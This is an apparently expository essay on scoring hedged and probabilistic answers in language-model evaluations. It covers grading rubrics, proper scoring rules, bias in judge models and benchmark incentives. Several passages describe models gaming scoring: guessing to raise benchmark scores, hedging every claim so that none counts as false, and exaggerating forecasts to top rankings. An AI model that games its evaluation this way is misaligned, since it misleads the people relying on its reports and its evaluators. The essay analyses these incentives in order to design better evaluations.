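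The evaluator can also give the model a short list of probability words with agreed meanings. Sherman Kent proposed numerical ranges for such words at the CIA in 1964, and *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports that later survey results partly matched his ranges. The prompt could restrict "likely" to probabilities between 60% and 80% and exclude "might".

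A scale of five words that each cover 20 percentage points loses little precision. Rounding to the middle of a band moves a probability by 5 points on average. For a calibrated model, this adds only about 0.003 to the expected squared error, compared with the difference of 0.16 between the two readings of "might". Duan and colleagues found that making models include hedges from a list didn't significantly reduce their accuracy on maths problems. But a model may not apply the scale consistently, and users who haven't seen the scale will still read the words in their own way. Printing the percentages next to the word should help those users.

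Neither remedy works for answers that the evaluator has already collected. In that case the evaluator can keep "might" as a range, but combining the range into one score is difficult. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes the interval score, which researchers used to compare forecasts of COVID-19 cases. For a range from l to u, it is

(u − l) + k × (distance from the range to the true value),

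where the evaluator sets the penalty k in advance and lower scores are better. This works for case counts, which can fall inside the range. The true value of a yes-or-no claim is always 0 or 1, so it falls outside any range such as 0.1 to 0.6.

With k = 4, that range scores 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 if the claim is false and 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.1 if it is true. If a model assigns the claim a 40% probability of being true, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 1.38. The model could guarantee a better score of 1 by giving the uninformative range from 0 to 1. At this penalty, the range from 0 to 1 is the best answer for any probability between 25% and 75%.

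Konek cites a 2012 proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no continuous single-number score can guarantee that a forecaster's real lower and upper probabilities are its uniquely best report. Konek's own approach penalises a forecaster both for committing to false judgments and for failing to commit to true ones, but he presents it as unfinished.

Until a better method exists, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest squared errors across the range of probabilities that "might" could mean, here 0.01 and 0.36, and rank two models only if their order is the same throughout that range. Under this rule, the evaluator would not rank the model that said "might" above or below the one that said "40%".

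## Writing a rubric for hedged answers

Most benchmarks give the judge model a rubric, a set of written rules for sorting answers into a few grades, rather than turning words like "might" into probabilities. The rules for hedged answers vary a lot between benchmarks, and they determine whether a model scores best by guessing, hedging or declining to answer.

### SimpleQA and its revision

SimpleQA marks an answer incorrect if it contradicts the key, even in a hedge and even if the answer also contains the right name. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) uses the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The key is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst but adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is graded incorrect.

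*SimpleQA Verified* reproduces a grading prompt that does not penalize hedging a right answer. For example, it counts "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as a correct answer to a question about Barack Obama's children. Because the grade depends only on the claim being hedged, an evaluator can use it to measure how often the model's best guess is right, but not whether the model hedged in the right places.

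Google's *SimpleQA Verified* looked for answers that the original prompt handled inconsistently. The judge graded each response ten times, at a setting that made its output more random, and the researchers read the responses whose grades varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were a recurring problem. For example, when asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied only that he had been there a very long time.

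The revised prompt allows a response to mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, which the judge then grades. For example, "It could be the cache or the disk, but the cache is more likely" is graded as "the cache". A response that never commits counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses until one matches the key. Vague figures also count as not attempted. If the key is 120,000, "more than 50,000" earns no credit, although it is true.

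What a "not attempted" grade costs depends on how the benchmark combines the grades. Both versions of SimpleQA use an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. If C is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and A is the share it attempts, this simplifies to

F1 = 2C / (1 + A).

An extra guess always raises A, but it raises C only if the guess is right. Under the formula, a guess improves the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1 score. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, for an F1 score of 28.3%. GPT-4o attempted 97.0% and got 35.5% of those right, for an F1 score of 34.9%. Claude would have gained, on average, from any guess with more than a 14% chance of being right. If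 it had guessed on every question it declined and got a quarter of them right, it would have overtaken GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats hedged answers as separate outcomes. From best to worst, its ranking is:

1. confident right answer
2. hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. hedged wrong answer
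5. confident wrong answer

This is from the October 2025 version, which adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. It suggests "It might be" for a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, and advises against percentages unless someone asks for them. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. The summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention the ranking, so the ranking probably still stands, though the summary leaves out some small changes.

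To use the ranking as a rubric, an evaluator has to assign points to each outcome. Evenly spaced points follow OpenAI's order but never make hedging the best choice. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. If the model's answer is right with probability p, stating it confidently earns 2p − 1 on average, and hedging earns half of that. Above 50%, the confident answer scores better. Below 50%, both lose points on average, so the model should say nothing.

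Hedging is not worthwhile at any level of confidence unless it reduces the penalty for a wrong answer by a larger proportion than it reduces the reward for a right one. In this example, hedging halves both, so it doesn't meet that condition.

### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading rules are one reason models state falsehoods confidently. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern the model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

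Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so a model gets its highest expected score by always guessing. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher than one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

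Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks score answers. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model to score answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

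The survey is small and dates from September 2025, but adding new tests would not easily solve the problem it describes, because a model that did well on a special test of honesty about uncertainty would still lose points on the other nine. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

### Confidence targets

They propose telling the model, in each question, how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

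p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence p exceeds the target t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it expects to gain 0.6. Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this target as 2, but their formula gives 3, and Burns (2025) also uses 3 in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*. With a penalty of 2, a model would expect to gain from answering whenever it is more than 67% sure, instead of 75%.

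Exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT also deducted marks for wrong answers. Stating the target matters because no single penalty suits every use. Without a stated target, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the question states the target, one model can be the best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers.

A confidence target doesn't determine how to grade "the fault might be in the cache". Kalai and colleagues consider only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", though they acknowledge that models can also signal uncertainty by hedging or omitting details. A judge that counts the hedge as an answer deducts 3 points if the disk turns out to be at fault, while one that counts it as "I don't know" gives 0 whatever the fault is. Either way, a model that is 60% sure of the cache gains nothing on average by mentioning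 it, and if it doesn't, the engineer loses a useful lead.

Asking the same question with several targets would recover some of that information. A model that names the cache at t = 0.5 but declines to answer at t = 0.75 presumably puts the probability between the two.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Burns objects that penalties of this kind look only at the answer a model gives, and ignore how it divides its belief among the alternatives. Suppose two models answer a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C, and both give C a probability of 40%. The first gives 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know". The second gives 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know". Burns would score the second model higher, using the Distributional Correctness Score:

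(probability of the correct answer − probability of all wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

The first model gets (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19 and the second gets (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 0. Burns adapted 12 benchmarks and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score on any benchmark was 0.19, from a model whose ordinary accuracy on that benchmark was 67.8%.

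The score distinguishes ignorance from error, but it discourages honest uncertainty between two real possibilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a cache fault and 40% to a disk fault. If it reports those figures, it scores 0.2 when the cache is at fault and −0.2 when the disk is, for an expected score of 0.04. If it claims to be certain of the cache, it scores 1 or −1, for an expected score of 0.2. The Brier score favors the honest report, which has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the false certainty.

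Burns says the score is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour, not to elicit accurate probabilities. Computing the score also requires a fixed list of answers and a probability for each, which an evaluator with only the model's prose doesn't have.

### How judge models treat hedged answers

A well-designed rubric only helps if the judge follows it. Some judges disregard the answer key when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and some also mark answers down for hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test for this bias against hedging. EMBER starts with 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already graded. GPT-4o added common hedges such as "I'm not sure", and people checked that the results read naturally. Each judge saw the question, the key and one answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The table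 shows the results for answers originally written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Right answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
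| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges rejected more answers, both correct and wrong, when they were hedged. Their better performance on wrong answers therefore reflects a general tendency to reject hedges rather than sharper judgment. GPT-4-turbo was slightly more likely to accept hedged answers. On a sample of 100 answers, human graders were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%).

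Some of the added hedges were strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then named an actor's character. A judge might reasonably take that for a refusal. This could explain part of the effect, but probably not a fall as large as Llama-3-8B's.

The bias can also reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of direct comparisons. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers reduced its win rate to 22.8%.

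Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, expected to find the same bias in other languages. They wrote right and wrong answers to 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with a plain and a hedged version of each. In a pilot with 80 answers, their judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 95% of the plain right answers and only 60% of the hedged ones. But some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After Datta and Baitalik rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 5,120 answers, the gap disappeared, and the judge was right 99.8% of the time on both styles.

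When the judge compared two answers, however, it strongly preferred the plain one. If both were right, it chose the plain answer in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four a tie. It called ties far more often when both answers were wrong, in 1,134 of 1,280 cases. The judge almost never favored style over correctness, choosing a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one in only two of 1,280 comparisons.

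This preference is consistent with OpenAI's ranking, which places a confident right answer above a hedged right one. But the judge prefers the unhedged answer whether or not the model had grounds for its confidence. Training a model on such comparisons would teach it to stop hedging.

Datta and Baitalik tested one judge on short facts, so other judges may still penalise hedges in single answers. Their pilot also shows that clumsy wording can easily create an apparent bias. An evaluator should grade hedged answers one at a time and test the judge on natural examples from the task being evaluated.

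### Models that hedge everything

Rubrics are also too lenient on hedges whenever they count false statements but exempt anything hedged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* to study how false claims spread among AI agents that share a store of notes. A judge labelled each claim as asserting a particular false proposition, asserting the true one, or neither. The "neither" label covered hedges, questions and negations.

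The researchers exempted hedged claims because an earlier rule, which counted a claim as false if it cited a false source, had made many errors. For agents running on Claude Opus 5, it correctly counted 405 claims as false but wrongly counted 839 others, including hedges and comments about the sources. The new labels were also fairly reliable. A researcher who labelled 120 claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge on 86.7% of them. But under the new rule, an agent that put "might" in every sentence would never be counted as asserting a falsehood. MASK similarly exempts non-committal answers by classing them as evasive.

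In this invented example, four models with identical knowledge each diagnose the same 100 crashes. The first three always have the same best guess and differ only in how they word their reports. Their guess is right in 45 of 50 crashes where the evidence is clear, 20 of 40 where it is mixed, and 2 of 10 where it is poor.

| Model | Right answers under *SimpleQA Verified*'s rules | False assertions if hedges are exempt |
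|---|---|---|
| Careful: asserts when the evidence is clear, hedges when it is mixed, otherwise says "I don't know" | 65 | 5 |
| Always asserts its best guess | 67 | 33 |
| Always says its best guess "might" be the cause | 67 | 0 |
| Always says it might be the cache, the disk, the network or the power supply | 0 | 0 |

The careful model gives the engineer the most useful reports, but it doesn't rank first in either column. It loses two points in the first column because it declines the ten hardest cases.

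One remedy is to require hedged answers to be informative, since an answer like "the fault is somewhere in the server" is unlikely to be wrong but doesn't help much. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats an uncertain answer as a set of possibilities, and "I don't know" as the set of all possible answers. Its system samples a model's answers repeatedly and writes a vaguer claim that covers several of them. If the model's answers for the largest US city vary between Los Angeles and New York, the system might answer "a coastal city", which is true. On difficult questions, this let a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on factual accuracy, because the measure didn't penalise vagueness.

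An evaluator can measure informativeness by counting the suspected components an answer sets aside. The fourth model sets aside none of the four, so it gets no credit. But the third model singles out one component every time, so it passes this test.

The evaluator can also count empty hedges, which are hedged guesses that name a particular component when nothing in the log is a reason to single it out. This test is less effective against a model that attaches a superficial reason to every guess, such as "the log mentions the cache", unless the judge checks whether the reason supports the claim. The third model would pass in most cases, because it usually has some evidence for its guesses.

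A separate label for hedges exposes the third model. If the judge records whether each report asserts a cause, denies one or does neither, and sorts the "neither" group into hedged guesses and non-answers, the evaluator can see that this model never asserts anything. The evaluator can also compare how often each kind of claim is right. The careful model is right in 90% of its assertions and 50% of its hedged guesses, so the engineer can use its wording to judge how likely a claim is to be right. The third model says "might" whether it has a 90% or a 20% chance of being right.

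### A sample rubric for the crash report

The rubric below keeps these labels separate and gives the judge one task at a time.

1. **Label the report.** The judge sees the model's report, but neither the log nor the repair record. It names the component that the report singles out, if any, and chooses one label:
   - *Asserts*: the report names one component as the cause without a hedge.
   - *Leans*: it singles out one component with a hedge such as "might", "probably" or "I think".
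   - *Leaves open*: it lists several components without preferring one, or says that it doesn't know.
   - *Denies*: it only rules a component out.
2. **Check the support.** In a separate run, the judge sees the log and the report. It quotes the lines that give a reason to single out that component, or answers "none".
3. **Compare with the repair record.** Ordinary code checks whether the named component was at fault and assigns the points.

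| Label | Component at fault | Component not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts | 5 | −7 |
| Leans | 3 | −1 |
| Leaves open | 0 | 0 |

These points follow OpenAI's ranking and also make hedging worthwhile. If the named component is at fault with probability p, asserting earns 12p − 7 points on average and leaning earns 4p − 1. Leaning is better than leaving the question open when p is above 25%, and asserting is better than leaning when p is above 75%. These thresholds suit cases where a one-in-four chance is enough to make a component worth checking, but a flat assertion might lead the engineer to replace it. If checking is expensive, the evaluator should raise the lower threshold.

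Denials earn no points, because a model could collect points by ruling out parts that nobody suspected. The evaluator should still count false denials, since they could lead the engineer away from the real fault.

Under this rubric, the careful model gets 230 points for its 100 reports. The model that always hedges its best guess with "might" gets 168, the one that always asserts gets 104, and the one that lists every component gets 0. A model that had not read the log and was right only 15% of the time would lose 40 points by hedging every answer.

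In the original crash, the judge would label "the fault might be in the cache" as *leans* and quote the cache warnings in support. The disk was at fault, so the report loses 1 point, whereas "the fault is in the cache" would have lost 7. A reasonable hedge can lose a point, but a model whose hedged guesses are right half the time still gains an average of 1 point per guess. The evaluator should report the support check result separately from the points.

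The evaluator also has to decide whether to put the rubric's point values in the model's prompt. Including them is fairer, because the model otherwise has no information about the size of the penalty for a wrong assertion. But they may change how the model words its reports, and the engineer's prompt won't contain them. An evaluator who wants to know what the engineer would normally read should leave them out.

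Before using the rubric, the evaluator should test the judge on about a hundred reports, each in a plain and a hedged version. The judge should name the same component in both versions and change only the label.

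## Scoring a report against facts the model could not see

Under the crash-report rubric, the model loses a point because the disk was at fault, although nothing in the log pointed to the disk. An evaluator with records of many crashes can calculate how much of a model's total penalty came from missing information and how much from misusing the information it had. This requires a probability for each report, which the model can state or the evaluator can infer from the report's wording.

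### Why the Brier score favours honest probabilities

In symbols, the Brier score of a report is (q − X)², where q is the reported probability and X is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose the claim is true in a fraction p of the cases with the same evidence. A model that reports q in all of them gets an average score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting p. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

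Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.73, a model that reports 0.73 has an average error of 0.39, while one that reports 1 has an average error of 0.27. A developer who trained a model to reduce absolute error would teach it to overstate its confidence.

There are infinitely many proper scores. The best-known alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the Brier score penalises an error of ten percentage points equally at every probability, whereas the log score is much harsher near 0 and 1. A forecaster who is certain and wrong gets a log score of minus infinity.

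Paleka and colleagues warn that scores stop being strictly proper when some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose the repair record is wrong about whether the cache was at fault in a random 10% of cases. A model that puts the chance of a cache fault at 73% would get its best expected score by reporting 68%, the probability that the record lists a cache fault.

### Missing information and misused evidence

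The formula for one kind of evidence extends to a whole set of crashes. The evaluator groups the crashes by what the log shows, applies the formula to each group and averages the results:

average score = average of p(1 − p) + average of (q − p)².

The first part is the penalty that remains even if the model reads the log perfectly, so it measures missing information. The second part measures how badly the model uses the log. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that every proper score splits in this way.

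Suppose the cache is at fault in 40% of crashes. A clue, such as a run of cache warnings, appears in the log in 80% of those crashes and 20% of the others. Out of 100 crashes, the numbers would be:

| | Cache at fault | Cache not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue in the log | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| No clue | 8 | 48 | 56 |

The right report is therefore 32/44, or 0.73, when the log contains the clue, and 8/56, or 0.14, when it doesn't. A model that always gives these reports has an expected Brier score of

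0.44 × (32/44) × (12/44) + 0.56 × (8/56) × (48/56) = 0.156.

Someone who never saw the log could do no better than to say 0.4 every time, which scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

An overconfident model that assigns a probability of 0.9 with the clue and 0.1 without it scores 0.170. Only 0.014 of that comes from its overconfidence. The other 0.156 arises because the log doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, and no amount of training in reading logs would remove it.

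Forecasters traditionally split the score differently, into uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives this version for any proper score. *Uncertainty* is the score from always giving the overall rate, here 0.24. *Resolution* measures how well the model's reports separate crashes with different chances of a cache fault. *Reliability* measures how far each reported probability is from the actual frequency, so despite the name, a lower figure is better. For the overconfident model,

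0.240 − 0.084 + 0.014 = 0.170.

In this example, the reliability term equals the whole penalty for misusing the log, but that isn't always true. A model that ignores the log and always assigns a probability of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, even though it fails to use the log's evidence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore separate miscalibration from the loss that occurs when a model gives the same probability to cases it could distinguish using its evidence.

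| Report with clue / without clue | Miscalibration | Ignored evidence | Missing information | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 / 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.170 |
| 0.4 / 0.4 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.240 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.280 |

A developer can easily repair miscalibration without changing the model, by replacing every 0.9 with 0.73 and every 0.1 with 0.14. Substitution can't help the model that always reports 0.4, because its reports are the same whether or not a log contained the clue. A calibration check would also miss this problem. In a worked example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, 0.26 of a Brier score of 0.71 comes from the model, but miscalibration accounts for only 0.19 of that.

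Whether information counts as missing depends on the evidence set. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) makes every limit on accuracy conditional on a "declared information set" for this reason. If the model had a disk-checking tool but never ran it, an evaluator could declare the tool's results part of the evidence set. Any part of the 0.156 that those results would have removed would then count as misuse.

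### When more information gives a better score

*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) calls a forecaster ideal if it reports exactly the probability that its information supports. The paper proves that if one ideal forecaster has all of another's information and more, its expected score under any strictly proper rule is at least as good as the other's. The two expected scores are equal only if the extra information never changes the probability. For example, learning who was on call that night probably wouldn't change the probability for a forecaster that already has the log.

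In the crash-log example, an ideal forecaster scores 0.24 with only the overall rate, 0.156 with the log, and 0 with a conclusive repair record. An evaluator with more information that compares its verdicts with the model's reports will therefore look more accurate than the model, even if the model made no mistakes.

The theorem doesn't cover forecasters who misuse their information. Suppose the clue were weaker, appearing in 60% of cache faults and 40% of other crashes. A model that treated it as conclusive, reporting a probability of 1 with the clue and 0 without it, would be wrong 40% of the time and score 0.40, worse than the 0.24 that someone who had never opened the log could score.

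*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states a similar result for people who start from the same prior probabilities. This condition is easy to break in practice. If a model believes caches cause 5% of crashes when the real figure is 40%, it will report the wrong probability even if it updates sensibly on the log.

The theorem also requires one evidence set to contain the other, which isn't true when the model read the log and the evaluator read users' complaints. Bröcker uses a broader test, under which a forecaster is better informed if it could imitate the other's forecasts by adding randomness to its own. For instance, if the log's reader reported the opposite of what the log shows a third of the time, the original 80%/20% clue would become one that appears 60% and 40% of the time. An ideal reader of the log will therefore outscore an ideal reader of another document whose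 clue is that weak, even though neither has seen the other's evidence. If neither forecaster could imitate the other, theory alone doesn't determine which will score better.

### Why one crash is not enough

Even an ideal forecaster with more information often scores worse on a single case than an uninformed one. If the log contains the clue but the disk is at fault, the right report of 0.73 scores 0.53, which is worse than the 0.16 for the uninformed report of 0.4. If the cache fails without leaving the clue, the right report of 0.14 also scores worse than the uninformed report. Together, these cases make up 20% of crashes.

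MacKay separates luck from skill with an identity for single forecasts. With lower scores better, it is

(q − X)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)².

The middle term is luck, which averages to zero over many cases with the same evidence. Suppose the overconfident model had diagnosed the original crash, in which the log was full of cache warnings but the disk was failing. Its report of 0.9 that the cache was at fault would score 0.81, of which 0.20 is unavoidable uncertainty, 0.58 is bad luck and 0.03 is the model's error. If the cache had been at fault, the same report would have scored 0.01, because good luck would have reduced the penalty by 0.22, but the model's error would still have been 0.03.

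An evaluator can't calculate this split from one crash, because p is a frequency among crashes with similar evidence. For a single report, the evaluator can only judge whether the log contained evidence for the claim, as the rubric's support check does.

A large sample is needed before the better forecaster is likely to get the better score. MacKay considers events with a true probability of 50% and a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points. After 100 questions, this forecaster still has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities. After 400, the chance is about 2%. In the crash-log example, the overconfident model's chance of outscoring the ideal one would fall to 2% after about 220 crashes.

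MacKay won a 64-match World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 and concludes that the victory was probably luck. Rankings can also undermine a proper score. If only first place earns a reward, forecasters who are slightly behind near the end have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts and hope to be lucky. A developer who cares only about topping a leaderboard has the same incentive.

### The forecaster's dilemma

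Selecting cases by how they turned out is a different problem that a larger sample doesn't solve. People tend to review forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and the country's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if people judge forecasters only after disasters, forecasters do best by predicting disaster every time.

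A simulation of 10,000 observations compared a forecaster who best used the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the highest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

The same thing happens if an evaluator reviews only the crashes in which the cache was at fault, or only those in which it wasn't:

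| Report with clue / without clue | All crashes | Only cache faults | Only other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.156 | 0.206 | 0.122 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| 1 / 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 1 |

If only crashes caused by cache faults are scored, the overconfident model scores higher than the one that reports the right probabilities, and a model that attributes every crash to the cache gets a perfect score. An evaluator can easily make this mistake of selecting cases by their outcome by reviewing only reports that led to complaints, or only hedged claims that turned out to be false.

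Giving some outcomes more weight causes a milder version of the problem. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) describes a weighted Brier score, which is the mean of two averages, one over events that happened and one over events that didn't. The weighting was meant to stop a model from scoring well just by giving low probabilities, since most of the events didn't happen. But the weighted score isn't proper. In the crash-log example, a model would get its best weighted score by reporting 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.73 and 0.14.

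Lerch and colleagues explain that an evaluator can safely select cases by what the model reported. For example, the evaluator can examine every crash for which the model reported 0.9 and find that the cache was at fault in 73% of them. Selecting by what the log contained is also safe, because Holzmann and Eulert's results hold within each group of cases that the forecaster could identify from its information. If low-probability faults matter most, the evaluator can use a proper score that puts more weight on errors at low probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests one such score, Beta(2,8).

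### Confident captures in hidden-information chess

A chess variant provides a more realistic test of reports about facts a model can't see. In Joshi (2026), *Confident at the moment of action*, players win by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The Regent is the king at first, but from their fourth turn players can secretly transfer the role to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. The software logged the transfers, so Joshi could check these probabilities afterwards.

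The main results are for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. When it captured a piece that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the Regent, the piece was the Regent in 0 of 22 cases in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second. Across all its captures, its Brier score for the captured piece was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 scored by a baseline that gave every remaining enemy piece the same probability.

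Captures are not a fair sample of the model's beliefs. Joshi notes that a piece the model can capture is less likely than others to be the Regent, and the baseline doesn't account for this. A correct capture also ends the game, so each game can have at most one. The figure of 1 in 62 therefore doesn't show how often the model's confident beliefs are right. However, when Joshi scored the model's beliefs on every turn after transfers became possible, the model also did worse than the equal-probability baseline, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

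Low accuracy alone doesn't show that the model misused its evidence. Once transfers were possible, no predictor Joshi tested reliably beat equal probabilities, not even a purpose-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state. This was partly because the computer opponent timed its transfers almost at random. But if nobody can tell where the Regent is, the model should spread its probability widely.

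Any player could have used the baseline, so an ideal player's expected score would be at least as good. Apart from sampling error, the difference of about 0.124 is therefore a minimum estimate of how much the model lost by misusing its evidence in these captures. The true loss was larger if an ideal player would have taken into account that captured pieces are unlikely to be Regents.

Other models did better, though the samples were tiny. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 high-confidence captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Only the difference between Flash-Lite and Pro was statistically clear. In another benchmark that Joshi cites, Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of 15 models, so its results here are a poor guide to models in general.

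Joshi also describes a game that Flash-Lite won by accident. The model had given two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the Regent, and a third square no chance. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece was the Regent. A test that recorded only wins would have counted this game as a success.

### Fabricated evidence on unknowable questions

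Some questions have no useful evidence. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether share prices would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. They answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators.

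With the full panel, the answers had a Brier score of 0.281, compared with 0.250 for saying 50% every time. In the traditional split,

0.250 − 0.008 + 0.039 = 0.281.

Nearly all the penalty was unavoidable. The models' probabilities contained so little useful information that it reduced the penalty by only 0.008, while miscalibration increased the penalty by about five times that amount.

In another experiment, Aggarwal tested whether the content of the panel mattered. The 12 models answered 24.5% of the time when given a few real figures and 37.6% when given a full panel of them. When every figure in the full panel came from a different date, they still answered 36.8% of the time. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase, going from 1.4% with a few figures to 40.3% with either full panel. Four models never answered with any panel, although one of these mostly produced output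 that the software couldn't read. Three others answered nearly every time.

But answering isn't necessarily a mistake. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment, including 50%, which is the right report for a coin flip. Counting only answers at least 15 points from 50% would reduce the 54.0% figure to 7.5%. The Brier result is better evidence of misuse, but it comes from only 40 cases, and the models agreed with each other about 90% of the time, so a single turn in the market could have made most of them wrong at once. Aggarwal also balanced the cases so that prices rose in half of them, which is a mild form of selecting by outcome, though the original pool was already nearly balanced.

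When told to classify each question before acting, the models recognised it as inherently unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. Across the bare and full-panel versions, they answered only 0.4% of the questions they had classified that way.

An evaluator can run a similar control for crash reports by replacing the log with a plausible one from a different crash. If the model's reports are just as confident and are about the cache just as often, the model is probably responding to the presence of a log rather than its contents.

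### When the best achievable score is unknown

The crash-log example specified how often the clue appears, so the best possible score was known. Evaluators rarely have this information in practice, but they can still learn something about how well a model used its evidence.

The easiest approach is to compare models that had the same evidence. The penalty for missing information is then the same for all of them, so any difference in expected score comes from how they used the evidence. The models scoring 0.170 and 0.240 differ by 0.070 in how much they lost by misusing the evidence, whatever the best achievable score is. This is only approximate for real models, because their training is part of their evidence and one may know more about servers than another.

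Two forecasters' average scores can differ because of sampling error. MacKay estimates that if their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions need to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

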